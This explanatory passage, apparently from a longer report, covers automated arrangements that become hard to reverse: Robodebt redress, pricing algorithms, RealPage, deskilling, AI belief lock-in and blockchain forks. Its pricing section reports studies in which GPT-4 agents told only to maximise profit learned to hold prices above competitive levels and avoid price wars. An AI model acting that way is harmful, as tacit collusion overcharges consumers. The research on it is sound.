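Whether Robodebt's unlawfulness took long to detect depends on whose recognition counts. If detection means the point when it became clear to officials, in 2017 at the latest, the scheme ran for roughly two years before detection and more than two years after. Much of what looks like slow detection was reluctance to act on information people inside the government already had, and a better monitoring system would not have helped much with that.

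The audit trail was late for a different reason. The authorities recognised the need almost immediately, but more than twenty organisations had to agree on a design, share the cost and change their own systems to match, much as neighbouring railways had to change gauge together. Goodwill helped the authorities recognise the need sooner but did little to speed up the implementation.

### What made correction possible, and for whom

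Redress in both welfare cases depended heavily on records. Because the Australian government knew whom it had charged and how much each had paid, it could return most of the money without asking people to prove their loss. The victims got records of what officials had known only through the royal commission, and those records led to another A$475 million in compensation.

Someone also had to bring a case, and one person's debt is usually too small to justify a lawsuit, so a class action was the practical route. The law firm Gordon Legal took the Australian case on a no-win no-fee basis and promised to cover any of the other side's costs that the victims had to pay if they lost. Murphy thought the case would probably not have gone ahead otherwise. Politics and the press also helped. The royal commission was an election promise. In Michigan, opposition legislators led the campaign to reverse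 the findings, while newspapers published the error rates and asked the attorney general's office why it was still fighting the lawsuits.

All of this depended on people who understood the rules well enough to recognise a wrong debt, such as tribunal members, legal centres and some of the department's own staff. Refunds also required a defendant able to pay. Governments can raise A$1.4 billion over several years, but Knight Capital barely survived its own error, and a private lender that made an error like Robodebt might fail before repaying its customers.

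Even so, the compensation was partial. In Michigan, the settlement covered only people whose money the state first took after a certain date. In Australia, about 125,000 people registered for the new compensation, or 29% of those who had received unlawful debts. After the litigation funder's share and other deductions, the average payment is about A$3,500. The notice set caps of A$20,000 for distress resulting from financial loss and A$50,000 for personal injury, including psychiatric illness. Group members who didn't register get nothing more, although the settlement still binds them unless they opted out.

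Some of the harm could never be repaired. People went without food, and some took their own lives. The new settlement includes relatives who became mentally ill after a death that a false debt had contributed to, but Beach wrote that no sum of money could be adequate for the suffering. For the money, L (the time until the effects become lasting) was long enough that a refund in 2020 could undo a payment made in 2016, but for a person in despair over a debt notice it could be a matter of days.

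### How far the famous cases can be trusted

Robodebt and MiDAS are well documented because people exposed them, so they are a poor sample for judging how often correction succeeds. If a hundred agencies ran faulty systems, outsiders exposed twenty, and courts or governments corrected eighteen of those, the success rate among known cases would be 90%. But if nobody corrected the hidden ones, the true rate would be 18%.

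The sample is also skewed on duration. The famous cases exclude the quickest corrections, because a fault that staff notice in the first week does not lead to a royal commission. They also exclude faults that nobody has found yet, which may have lasted longest. The intervals in the table are therefore not averages, but they show that correction can take several years even when the error is a matter of simple division, the victims complain and a minister could end the scheme with one instruction.

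The flaw in averaging was simple enough to see without interpreting a neural network, so machine intelligence can't explain the delay, and more transparent software would not have shortened it much. Automation did contribute by letting a small policy decision reach hundreds of thousands of people without an official having to look at each file and notice that the student had been studying.

A legal centre could refute income averaging with one client's payslips, and the same argument applied to everyone else whose income varied. The same institutions would have had a harder job if a trained model had produced the debts from hundreds of variables, because showing that one debt was wrong would have revealed little about the others. AI could also help these institutions, for example by searching a million documents for warnings that officials ignored, but only after a court or an inquiry had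 obtained the documents.

Exposure also depended on the victims knowing they had been harmed. A person who receives a letter demanding A$5,200 knows the amount and has a reason to complain. Motorists who pay two cents a litre too much for petrol because of how the stations' software sets prices get no such letter, so they don't know how much they were overcharged and see no reason to complain.

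## Pricing algorithms that settle on high prices and keep them there

Motorists can overpay for petrol even if no station owner decides to overcharge them. Economists have studied automated pricing more closely than any other case in which software might create an arrangement that nobody chose. Competition normally keeps prices down because rivals can undercut a seller who charges too much. Pricing software can remove the incentive to undercut, either by reacting to each price cut almost at once or by learning from experience that cuts are unprofitable.

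### A fast shop and a slow one

A difference in speed is enough to raise prices at both of two competing firms without any collusion, as Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, showed. Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them nothing to supply. Shop 1 sells

q1 = 10 − 2p1 + p2

units a week, where p1 and p2 are the two prices, and shop 2's demand is the mirror image. If both set their prices at the same moment, each does best to charge a quarter of (10 + the other's price). Only one pair of prices satisfies both shops, 3.33 each. This is the competitive price, at which neither gains by changing its own price while the other's stays put.

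Now shop 2 buys software that immediately resets shop 2's price by the same formula whenever shop 1 changes its price. Shop 1 still changes its price once a week. It can work out that shop 2 will charge 2.5 + 0.25p1, so shop 1's profit will be p1 × (12.5 − 1.75p1), which is highest when p1 is 3.57. Shop 2's software then sets a price of 3.39.

| | Price, shop 1 | Price, shop 2 | Profit, shop 1 | Profit, shop 2 |
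|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at once | 3.33 | 3.33 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Shop 2 reacts to shop 1 | 3.57 | 3.39 | 22.3 | 23.0 |
| One owner runs both shops | 5.00 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

If shop 2's price stayed at 3.39, shop 1 could raise its profit from 22.32 to 22.42 by cutting its price from 3.57 to 3.35. But shop 2's software responds to the cut by lowering shop 2's price to 3.34, which reduces shop 1's profit to 22.23. Shop 1 therefore earns more by staying at 3.57, even though shop 2 takes some of its customers. A human manager might promise to match every cut and then not follow through. Software makes the promise credible because firms rewrite their pricing programs much less often than the programs change prices.

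Shop 1 also has no reason to start repricing as often as shop 2. If it did, both would again set prices at the same moment, and its profit would fall to 22.2. In Brown and MacKay's own numerical example, one of two equally fast firms would give up as much as 8% of its profits to become the slow one.

They also collected hourly prices for allergy drugs at five large American online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday mornings. The two fast retailers made extra price changes in the three days after a slow one changed its price. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more. The theory predicts this order, though slow retailers may also have customers who care less about price. In a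 simulation based on these data, the algorithms raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%.

### Two simple rules that meet at a high price

Prices can go much higher when both shops use software that reacts to the other's price. Suppose each program charges 1 plus seven-ninths of the other shop's latest price. Starting from 3.33, the prices climb to 4.41 in ten rounds and settle at 4.50. Each shop then earns 24.75, almost as much as under a single owner. Shop 1 can't earn more by switching its program off and picking a price by hand, because 4.50 is its most profitable price as long as shop 2 keeps following its rule.

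Neither rule contains a threat or any memory of the past, so an investigator who read the code might find nothing suspicious. But Brown and MacKay proved that rules this simple can support almost any prices, including low ones. They expect high prices partly because simulated firms that adjusted their rules by trial and error mostly ended up charging them.

Some pairs of pricing rules never settle on a price. Brown and MacKay mention two Amazon booksellers, one of which charged 0.9983 times its rival's price while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each full round raised both prices by about 27%, and the book eventually cost nearly $24 million. A price that high is an obvious sign that something has gone wrong, but a shopper who pays 4.50 instead of 3.33 can't tell from the price alone.

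*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) presents a later model in which one fast firm can raise prices even if its rival considers only today's profit and so could never take part in a cartel. The fast firm keeps to a rule for many periods. It undercuts the rival whenever the rival prices below a target, so the rival earns more by charging the target price. The outcome can be worse for consumers than collusion between the two firms.

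### Collusion learned by trial and error

Economists call high prices "collusion" only when a scheme of rewards and punishments makes each firm better off keeping its price up. In the example, two colluding shops would each charge 5 and earn 25 a week. A shop that secretly cut its price to 3.75 would earn 28.1. Suppose the other shop responds with a week-long price war that holds both to the competitive profit of 22.2. If it takes a week to notice the price cut, the cheat gains 3.1 and then loses 2.8, so cheating is slightly profitable. If its software notices within an hour, the cheat gains about 0.02 and still loses 2.8. Fast monitoring therefore makes collusion more stable, as *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) explains.

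People who run cartels usually have to talk to one another, which is how they get caught. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, asked whether programs could reach the same result without talking. They used *Q-learning*, a method in which a program keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge in every situation, such as each combination of recent prices. It usually picks the price with the best score and sometimes tries one at random. After each round it updates one score:

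new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit now + δ × best score in the next situation).

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ is the weight it gives to future profit. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and no instruction to collude. In the basic version, two of them competed with constant demand.

The programs consistently learned to charge well above the competitive price but somewhat below the monopoly price. When one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the old price. With three or four firms, prices were lower but still substantially collusive.

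The punishments matter because badly designed programs can also produce high prices by mistake. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak in which programs with no memory, which cannot punish anyone, restricted output even more than programs with memory. If high prices come from a failure to learn, a firm with better software will eventually discover that undercutting is profitable and prices will fall, but if punishment supports the high prices, better software may help maintain them.

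Researchers still disagree about which explanation fits. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes work by Abada and Lambin suggesting that the programs collude because they explore too little, and that forcing them to try more prices pushes the market back towards competition. Q-learning also looked impractical for real firms. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, which would take centuries at one price change a day, although prices began to rise much earlier. Competitors could also easily exploit them.

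### Language models and the fear of price wars

Language models arrive already trained, so the objection about learning time doesn't apply to them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds in a market like Calvano's. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 rounds, wrote down plans for its next turn, and set a price. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a machine. The agents could not message each other.

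The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the other stated that pricing below the competitor typically sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were much higher with the first set than with the second, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the maximum possible. A manager could easily write either instruction without thinking of collusion.

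To find out why, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the plans affected prices, the researchers restarted the simulations from earlier rounds, replacing an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that shrank over several rounds.

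GPT-4 is now an old model, but an August 2026 update to the paper reports that the results hold with GPT-5.2. They also hold with random noise, unequal demand and pairs of different pricing agents, and similar behaviour appeared in auctions. These checks answer several of the objections to the Q-learning studies, but they don't show what happens when a new competitor can enter or when managers override a price they dislike. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, suggests that more complicated programs with memory might have as much difficulty colluding as people do.

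High prices may not require advanced AI. Many online sellers use commercial repricing tools that offer a menu of ready-made rules. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), an experiment using an imitation of such a tool, raises the possibility that these menus nudge sellers towards less competitive strategies. If they do, the mechanism would be closer to the two simple rules above than to a strategy learned by a machine.

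### German petrol stations

Evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied the prices of every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018. Stations didn't disclose whether they used the software, so the economists looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

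Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a good manager might both buy the software and earn more anyway. The economists therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may subsidise software for all its stations, for reasons that have little to do with any one manager.

Adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 9% on average. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change, which counts against the idea that the software just forecast demand better. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted, but rose by 38% when both did, with prices up 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. The later version of the study uses somewhat different signs of adoption and finds fewer adopters, about 20%. Clark and Ershov,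 two of its authors, report that in this version margins rose by roughly 15% on average, and by almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all adopted.

In the 2021 draft, margins did not start to rise until about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Brown and MacKay think either collusion or a pair of fixed reaction rules could explain why margins rose only when both stations adopted. The delay seems to favour learning as the explanation, since fixed rules would have raised margins as soon as the stations switched them on.

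The study infers adoption from the same price data it uses to look for effects, and it reports no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any fuel brand or software company. The draft also includes little about how long the high margins lasted. If most stations adopted in mid-2017 and margins took a year to rise, the data cover only about six months of the higher margins.

### RealPage and the law on shared software

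Competition law is mostly about agreements, and there is no agreement when two programs arrive at high prices without communicating. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the research, notes that such strategies are legal in most jurisdictions. Regulators have found it easier to act when competitors share the same software and data.

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends daily rents to landlords. Landlords don't have to follow the recommendations, but critics argued that the software's access to confidential data helped landlords charge as much as possible, according to Newsday. After an investigation by ProPublica in 2022, tenants sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. The federal government sued the company in 2024 and six large landlords in January 2025. Prosecutors said one landlord began raising rents within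 a week of adopting the software and raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. RealPage's lawyer said its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, and a judge in North Carolina has since approved the deal, WSOC-TV reports. With limited exceptions, the software may no longer use competitors' non-public data to recommend rents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2025). RealPage may still train its models on such data if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases. The judgment lasts seven years but may end after four, according to Mondaq's *Last Years Rent RealPage Reaches Settlement Agreement with the Department of Justice*. One critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage*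 (2025) called the deal "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". That seems too strong because, although the deal leaves the software in use, it removes the current private data that made it different from a program that watches public listings.

The tenants' cases also ended in settlements. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved payments of nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the payments cover people who rented from users of the software between October 2018 and November 2025, and that the defendants deny wrongdoing. No court has decided whether the landlords conspired. Several states are still pursuing RealPage, and in September they told the North Carolina court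 that the federal deal does not end their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

In October 2025 New York passed a law against software that coordinates rents among landlords. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars firms in all industries from using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Both laws address shared software, and neither clearly covers two petrol stations with separate programs that track each other's public prices.

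A firm that uses a pricing model may still be held responsible for the prices it sets. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But knowing how a program works doesn't make its prices illegal.

### Who could bring the prices down

This case meets only some of the tests for lock-in drawn from the typewriter and the shopping agent. Either of two petrol stations could cut its price in minutes, without new equipment or anyone's consent, but neither has a reason to, because the other's software would match the cut before many motorists noticed. Motorists would like lower prices, but their only option is to drive to another town. A new competitor might bring prices down, but it would face the same instant reaction and could earn more by charging the high price too. The high price is therefore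 an *equilibrium*, a state in which no participant gains by being the only one to change, and it can persist despite competition for as long as the stations keep their software.

This arrangement is easier to correct by law than the one in the town with the shopping agent, because a petrol market needs no rebuilding before prices can fall, and a legislature could change the conditions that let pricing software react quickly. German stations have had to report price changes in real time since 2013, under a rule meant to help motorists find cheap petrol. Clark and Ershov point out that such rules also let pricing software monitor rivals perfectly.

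Authorities have difficulty finding cases and choosing remedies. Tenants could point to a company that collected their landlords' private data, and it still took about four years to get from the first lawsuits to the approved settlement. Two independent programs leave no such evidence, and high prices can have innocent causes. A partial remedy can also raise prices. Brown and MacKay (2025) cite a study by Byrne and colleagues of a petrol market in which a legal settlement left one retailer unable to observe and respond to its rivals' prices quickly. The resulting difference in speed raised prices, as it did for the two shops.

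## Why an automated arrangement becomes hard to take back

Petrol prices can fall within minutes once the stations' software stops tracking rivals, because nobody has rebuilt anything around the high price. Many automated systems are just as easy to withdraw in their first few months, when the old procedure still exists and the people who ran it still work there. Some years later the same organisation may be unable to go back, even if the software hasn't changed. Most of the changes that make withdrawal harder happen outside the software, and none of them requires machine speed, although speed can hasten some of them.

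### Fifty systems on one switch-over day

Suppose a welfare agency's payment software sends its results to fifty other systems, including those of the tax office, several banks and the landlords who receive rent directly. If the agency replaces the software on a single day, all fifty have to be ready. If each has a 98% chance of being ready, independently of the others, the chance that they all are is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With two hundred dependent systems, it is below 2%. The agency will probably postpone the change, and more organisations may connect to the old software in the meantime.

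Contracts and investments can have the same effect. A bank that sells bundles of loans to investors may have promised them it would keep to the lending rules in its current model. It then has to renegotiate with those investors, who have never seen the software, to change the model.

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) offers a simple model of how such dependence grows. An organisation gives each task to the provider with the highest score, which is quality divided by cost, plus a bonus for how well the provider fits existing processes. The bonus grows with use because other processes adjust to whoever does the work. Suppose an existing system has a quality-to-cost ratio of 1.0 and a bonus of 0.5, for a score of 1.5. A new rival with a ratio of 1.3 and no bonus loses, although it is 30% better value. If the two had started with half the work and a bonus of 0.25 each,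 the rival would have led by 1.55 to 1.25. These are the same increasing returns as in Arthur's contest between two technologies.

Shu and Wei give no measurements, and their result follows from the assumption that the bonus rises with use. This is plausible for most business software, but the size of the bonus must vary widely. It will be small where other systems connect through a published standard that a rival can also meet. Dependence also weakens if the old and new software can run side by side. Running both costs money, but each of the fifty organisations can then move when it is ready.

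### When the people who did the work have left

*Fallback capacity* is the staff, skill, records and equipment needed to run a function without the automated system. An organisation can lose this capacity without noticing, because it goes unused while the system works.

Suppose an agency has 200 trained staff when it automates and would need 120 to do the work by hand. It stops hiring, and 20% of the remaining staff leave each year. It has 160 after one year, 128 after two and 102 after three, so it falls below 120 in the third year. Nothing visible happens then, and the agency may not find out that it has too few staff until the system fails.

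The fewer people who can still teach the work, the longer the agency would take to recover. The table assumes that each trained person can train one other person a year, that new staff can then teach too, and that nobody leaves during the rebuilding.

| Years since automation | Trained staff left | Short of 120 by | Years to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | – | – |
| 3 | 102 | 18 | 1 |
| 7 | 42 | 78 | 2 |
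| 10 | 21 | 99 | 3 |
| 15 | 7 | 113 | 5 |

If the last trained person leaves, the agency has to start again from manuals and old files, if it still has them. The table also doesn't account for remaining staff losing skill through lack of practice. If that makes them 10% slower, the agency needs 133 people instead of 120 and is already short of staff by the end of the second year.

Keeping idle staff is often wasteful, but it can be worth the wages when an automated system might fail. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, recalls an argument that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made in 1974: when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, the ability to change course later has a value of its own. Suppose the agency would save €2 million in wages by dismissing its staff now instead of in a year's time. There is a 20% chance that the system will prove unusable within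 that year, and rebuilding the staff would then cost €15 million. The expected cost of rebuilding is therefore €3 million, which is more than the saving, so it is better to wait even though the system will probably work.

Li also distinguishes knowledge that people can relearn from knowledge that they can't store. Familiarity with a particular computer system is hard to pass on, but any competent person can acquire it with enough time. An oncologist's sense of what a patient means by "quality of life" forms during their conversations, and Li argues that writing it down as a rule destroys it. If so, an agency that replaces interviews with forms can train new interviewers later, but it can't recover what it would have learned from the interviews it didn't hold. Li also makes the much stronger claim that better AI will never take over such judgement, which rests more on social theory than on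 tests.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

Some of the best evidence on whether people lose skill when they work with AI comes from medicine, because clinics count results. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced an AI polyp detector at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, and used it on some days but not others.

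In the three months before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. After adjusting for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

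However, the study compared two periods that differed in more than the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

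The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with the AI. This is lower than the rate before they had any AI, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A lower rate would fit either a change in workload or patients that affected every examination, or a loss of care that the AI only partly made up for.

A larger study in Norway followed in June 2026. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had an AI detector, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

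| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they used the AI was statistically significant. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors used the AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. But their study could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that more research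 is needed and that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

In both countries the doctors went on examining patients themselves, with the AI pointing things out, so we can learn little from their experience about a welfare agency whose staff haven't decided a case for five years. The main worry there is simply that people who have left can't take over, however well they remember the work.

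### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Suppose a shop's software orders as many cartons of eggs each week as the shop sold the week before. Customers want 100 cartons a week. One week the lorry breaks down and only 60 arrive, so the shop sells 60. The software then orders 60 for the next week, the shop sells 60 again, and the order stays at 60 indefinitely. Every forecast matches the sales records, but each week customers who want another 40 cartons go elsewhere.

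The software learns from data that its own decisions have shaped, so more of the same data only confirms the mistake. Similarly, a bank gets no repayment data on the applicants its credit model rejects. The shop can cheaply uncover the mistake by recording when the shelf is empty, or by ordering too many eggs now and then to see whether they sell. But someone first has to suspect that the records are misleading, and a perfect forecasting record gives them no reason to.

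*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that something similar can happen to beliefs. Language models learn from what people write and prefer, people adopt some of what the models tell them, and the next models learn from those people. The hypothesis is that this loop eventually leaves a population with false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

In one mathematical model, a group of people tries to estimate an unknown number. In each round, everyone makes a slightly inaccurate measurement, tells an AI what they believe, and receives the AI's combination of everyone's beliefs. They treat the AI's answer as independent evidence even though it already includes their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same measurements twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from these overconfident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

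Let *n* be the number of people, *a* the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and *b* the weight each person gives the AI's, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group fails to settle on the truth if

*n* × *a* × *b* > 1.

With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough. The product is the factor by which old evidence grows on each trip from the people to the AI and back. If it is 1.1, fifty trips multiply the old evidence by 117, but if it is 0.9, they shrink it to about half a percent of its original size. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they can never outweigh the earliest ones when the factor is above 1. The old evidence builds up faster when the AI learns from its users more often. Fifty trips take fifty years if it learns once a year and less than two months if it learns daily.

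The proof establishes only that the group doesn't settle on exactly the true value. It may still settle very close, particularly if many people measured at the start. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each view less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge work against the loop.

They also ran a simulation in which 100 agents, all built on OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 Nano, held opinions on four topics from an online debating forum. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", the same model summarising their opinions. Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but the conditions favoured this result. The instructions told the agents how far to trust the authority, and no new evidence arrived that might have changed their minds.

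Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

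Qiu and colleagues call these findings early-stage evidence and are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version may attract different tasks, and the range of subjects people raise is only an indirect sign of what they believe. The egg shop is a stronger example for economic arrangements than the chatbot users, because it is clear how the shop's data went wrong.

### Unchecked work that piles up

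Organisations could catch many of these problems by having people check the machine's work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu (2026) expect such checking to become the scarcest resource in an economy full of AI agents. They argue that computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. The first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks, more work falls into what Catalini and colleagues call the "runaway risk zone", where it is cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

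Firms may still find it profitable to automate such work. Suppose a customer pays €10 for a task, the machine does it for €1, and a check that catches every fault costs €6. Without the check, 5% of tasks are faulty. Each fault does €200 of harm. The firm has to pay €40 of that, and other people bear the rest.

| | Firm's profit per task | Net benefit once all harm is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | €7 | −€1 |
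| Checked | €3 | €3 |

The firm more than doubles its profit by skipping the check, although the unchecked work does more harm than good. It would check the work if checking cost less than €2, or if it had to pay for more than €120 of the harm from each fault.

Unchecked work also makes the arrangement harder to leave. A firm that produces 1,000 documents a day and checks 100 of them has 225,000 unchecked documents after a year of 250 working days. Its checkers would need nine years to get through them at the same rate, and each year the arrangement continues adds another nine. Before the firm can move to another system or return to manual work, it has to know which records it can trust. Catalini and colleagues describe this backlog as a hidden debt.

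They also expect the supply of checkers to shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work when they are young, so automating junior jobs leaves fewer senior experts later. The experts who remain have reason to turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that will replace them. If the agency with 200 staff decided to start hiring again, it might find few qualified applicants.

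All this is theory, and it depends heavily on the assumption that verification stays tied to human time. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI that checks another AI may share its blind spots. But much checking has never needed a person for each item. Simple software can tell that two ledgers disagree, and it gets cheaper as computing does. The argument is strongest for work such as lending and hiring, where nobody can recognise a good decision until years later, if at all. Even there, Catalini and colleagues don't think the bad outcome is inevitable, provided that investment in checking keeps up with investment in agents.

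### Who gains if nothing changes

Even well-known faults can last, because correcting them takes money from someone. Suppose the operator of a shopping agent raises its fee by €10 a year for each of 100,000 households. The operator gains €1 million a year and can sensibly spend much of that on lawyers and lobbyists, while no household has reason to spend more than €10 a year opposing the increase. Robodebt lasted partly because each false debt looked like a saving to the government.

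The resistance can continue after the people who first profited have sold the company. If investors value the operator's extra income at ten times its yearly amount, the fee rise adds €10 million to the company's price. A buyer who pays that price gets only an ordinary return. If a regulator then reverses the fee rise, the buyer loses €10 million without ever having made an unusual profit, and will fight the reversal at least as hard as the old owner would have.

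Prices sometimes show how much people stand to gain. Tornado Cash is software that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. Holders of its token, TORN, can register to vote on some of its features and receive part of certain fees, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024). In November 2024 that court ruled that the US Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the software's core code, and the token's price rose fivefold, according to Baker McKenzie's *Price of TORN Token Quintuples After Fifth Circuit Reverses Lower Court* (2024). Investors evidently expected to benefit if the software survived. The price rise is evidence that they had a motive to defend it, but not that they campaigned to do so, since the six people who brought the case were users of Tornado Cash. Several of them wanted privacy for lawful reasons, including one who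 had used the software to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers.

Financial interest can also favour correction. After a theft on Ethereum in 2016, investors wanted their money back, and many of the people who could return it were willing to help.

### Reversing The DAO theft

Ethereum is a *blockchain*, a shared ledger kept in identical copies on many independent computers. Its currency is ether. People can also store programs called *smart contracts* on it, which make payments automatically when someone triggers them. The DAO was an investment fund written as a smart contract. In 2016, hackers exploited its code to take investors' ether.

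No bank or administrator could return the money. According to Fortune (2016), a group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood took some of it back by effectively stealing it again. The alternative was a *hard fork*, a change to Ethereum's rules that takes effect only on the computers that adopt it. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the software's development, could write the new version but couldn't make anyone run it. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote on 15 July that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make the decision, and asked the community what it wanted.

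The fork took place five days later. Under the technical specification published by Ethereum Improvement Proposals, all the ether in a list of accounts would move to a new contract at the start of block 1,920,000, and The DAO's investors could withdraw their share from there. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that about 12 million ether moved and that roughly 85% of miners, the operators who at that time added new entries to the ledger, adopted the change. Investors had already received 4.5 million ether when Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, announced the result. The fork left the record of the theft in place and added a transfer that the normal rules would have forbidden, so Fortune's description of it as a full rollback is inexact.

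Some users objected that the fork betrayed the technology's principles and that the people behind it had conflicts of interest. They kept the old version running under the name Ethereum Classic and declared that the blockchain "represents absolute truth". On their ledger, the ether never moved to the refund contract. Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the foundation put its resources into the changed ledger after looking at several measures of support, including a poll of ether holders, but didn't oppose the existence of other ledgers.

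The payments were therefore irreversible only as long as most operators chose to keep them. Reversing them was easier because the ether was still in a few known accounts. If the thief had spent it in thousands of shops, a reversal would have taken money from innocent people, and the fork would probably have had much less support.

### Code that its authors can no longer change

Tornado Cash pools deposits from many users. A user pays, say, 100 ether into a pool, receives a password, and later uses it to withdraw 100 ether to a different address. An outsider can see every deposit and withdrawal but can't tell which deposit matches which withdrawal. Each user becomes harder to trace as more people use the pool.

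The developers of Tornado Cash uploaded the software in 2019 and could at first alter its pools. In 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least twenty contracts unchangeable. Two years later the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The sanctions law let the government block "property" in which a foreign person or country has an interest.

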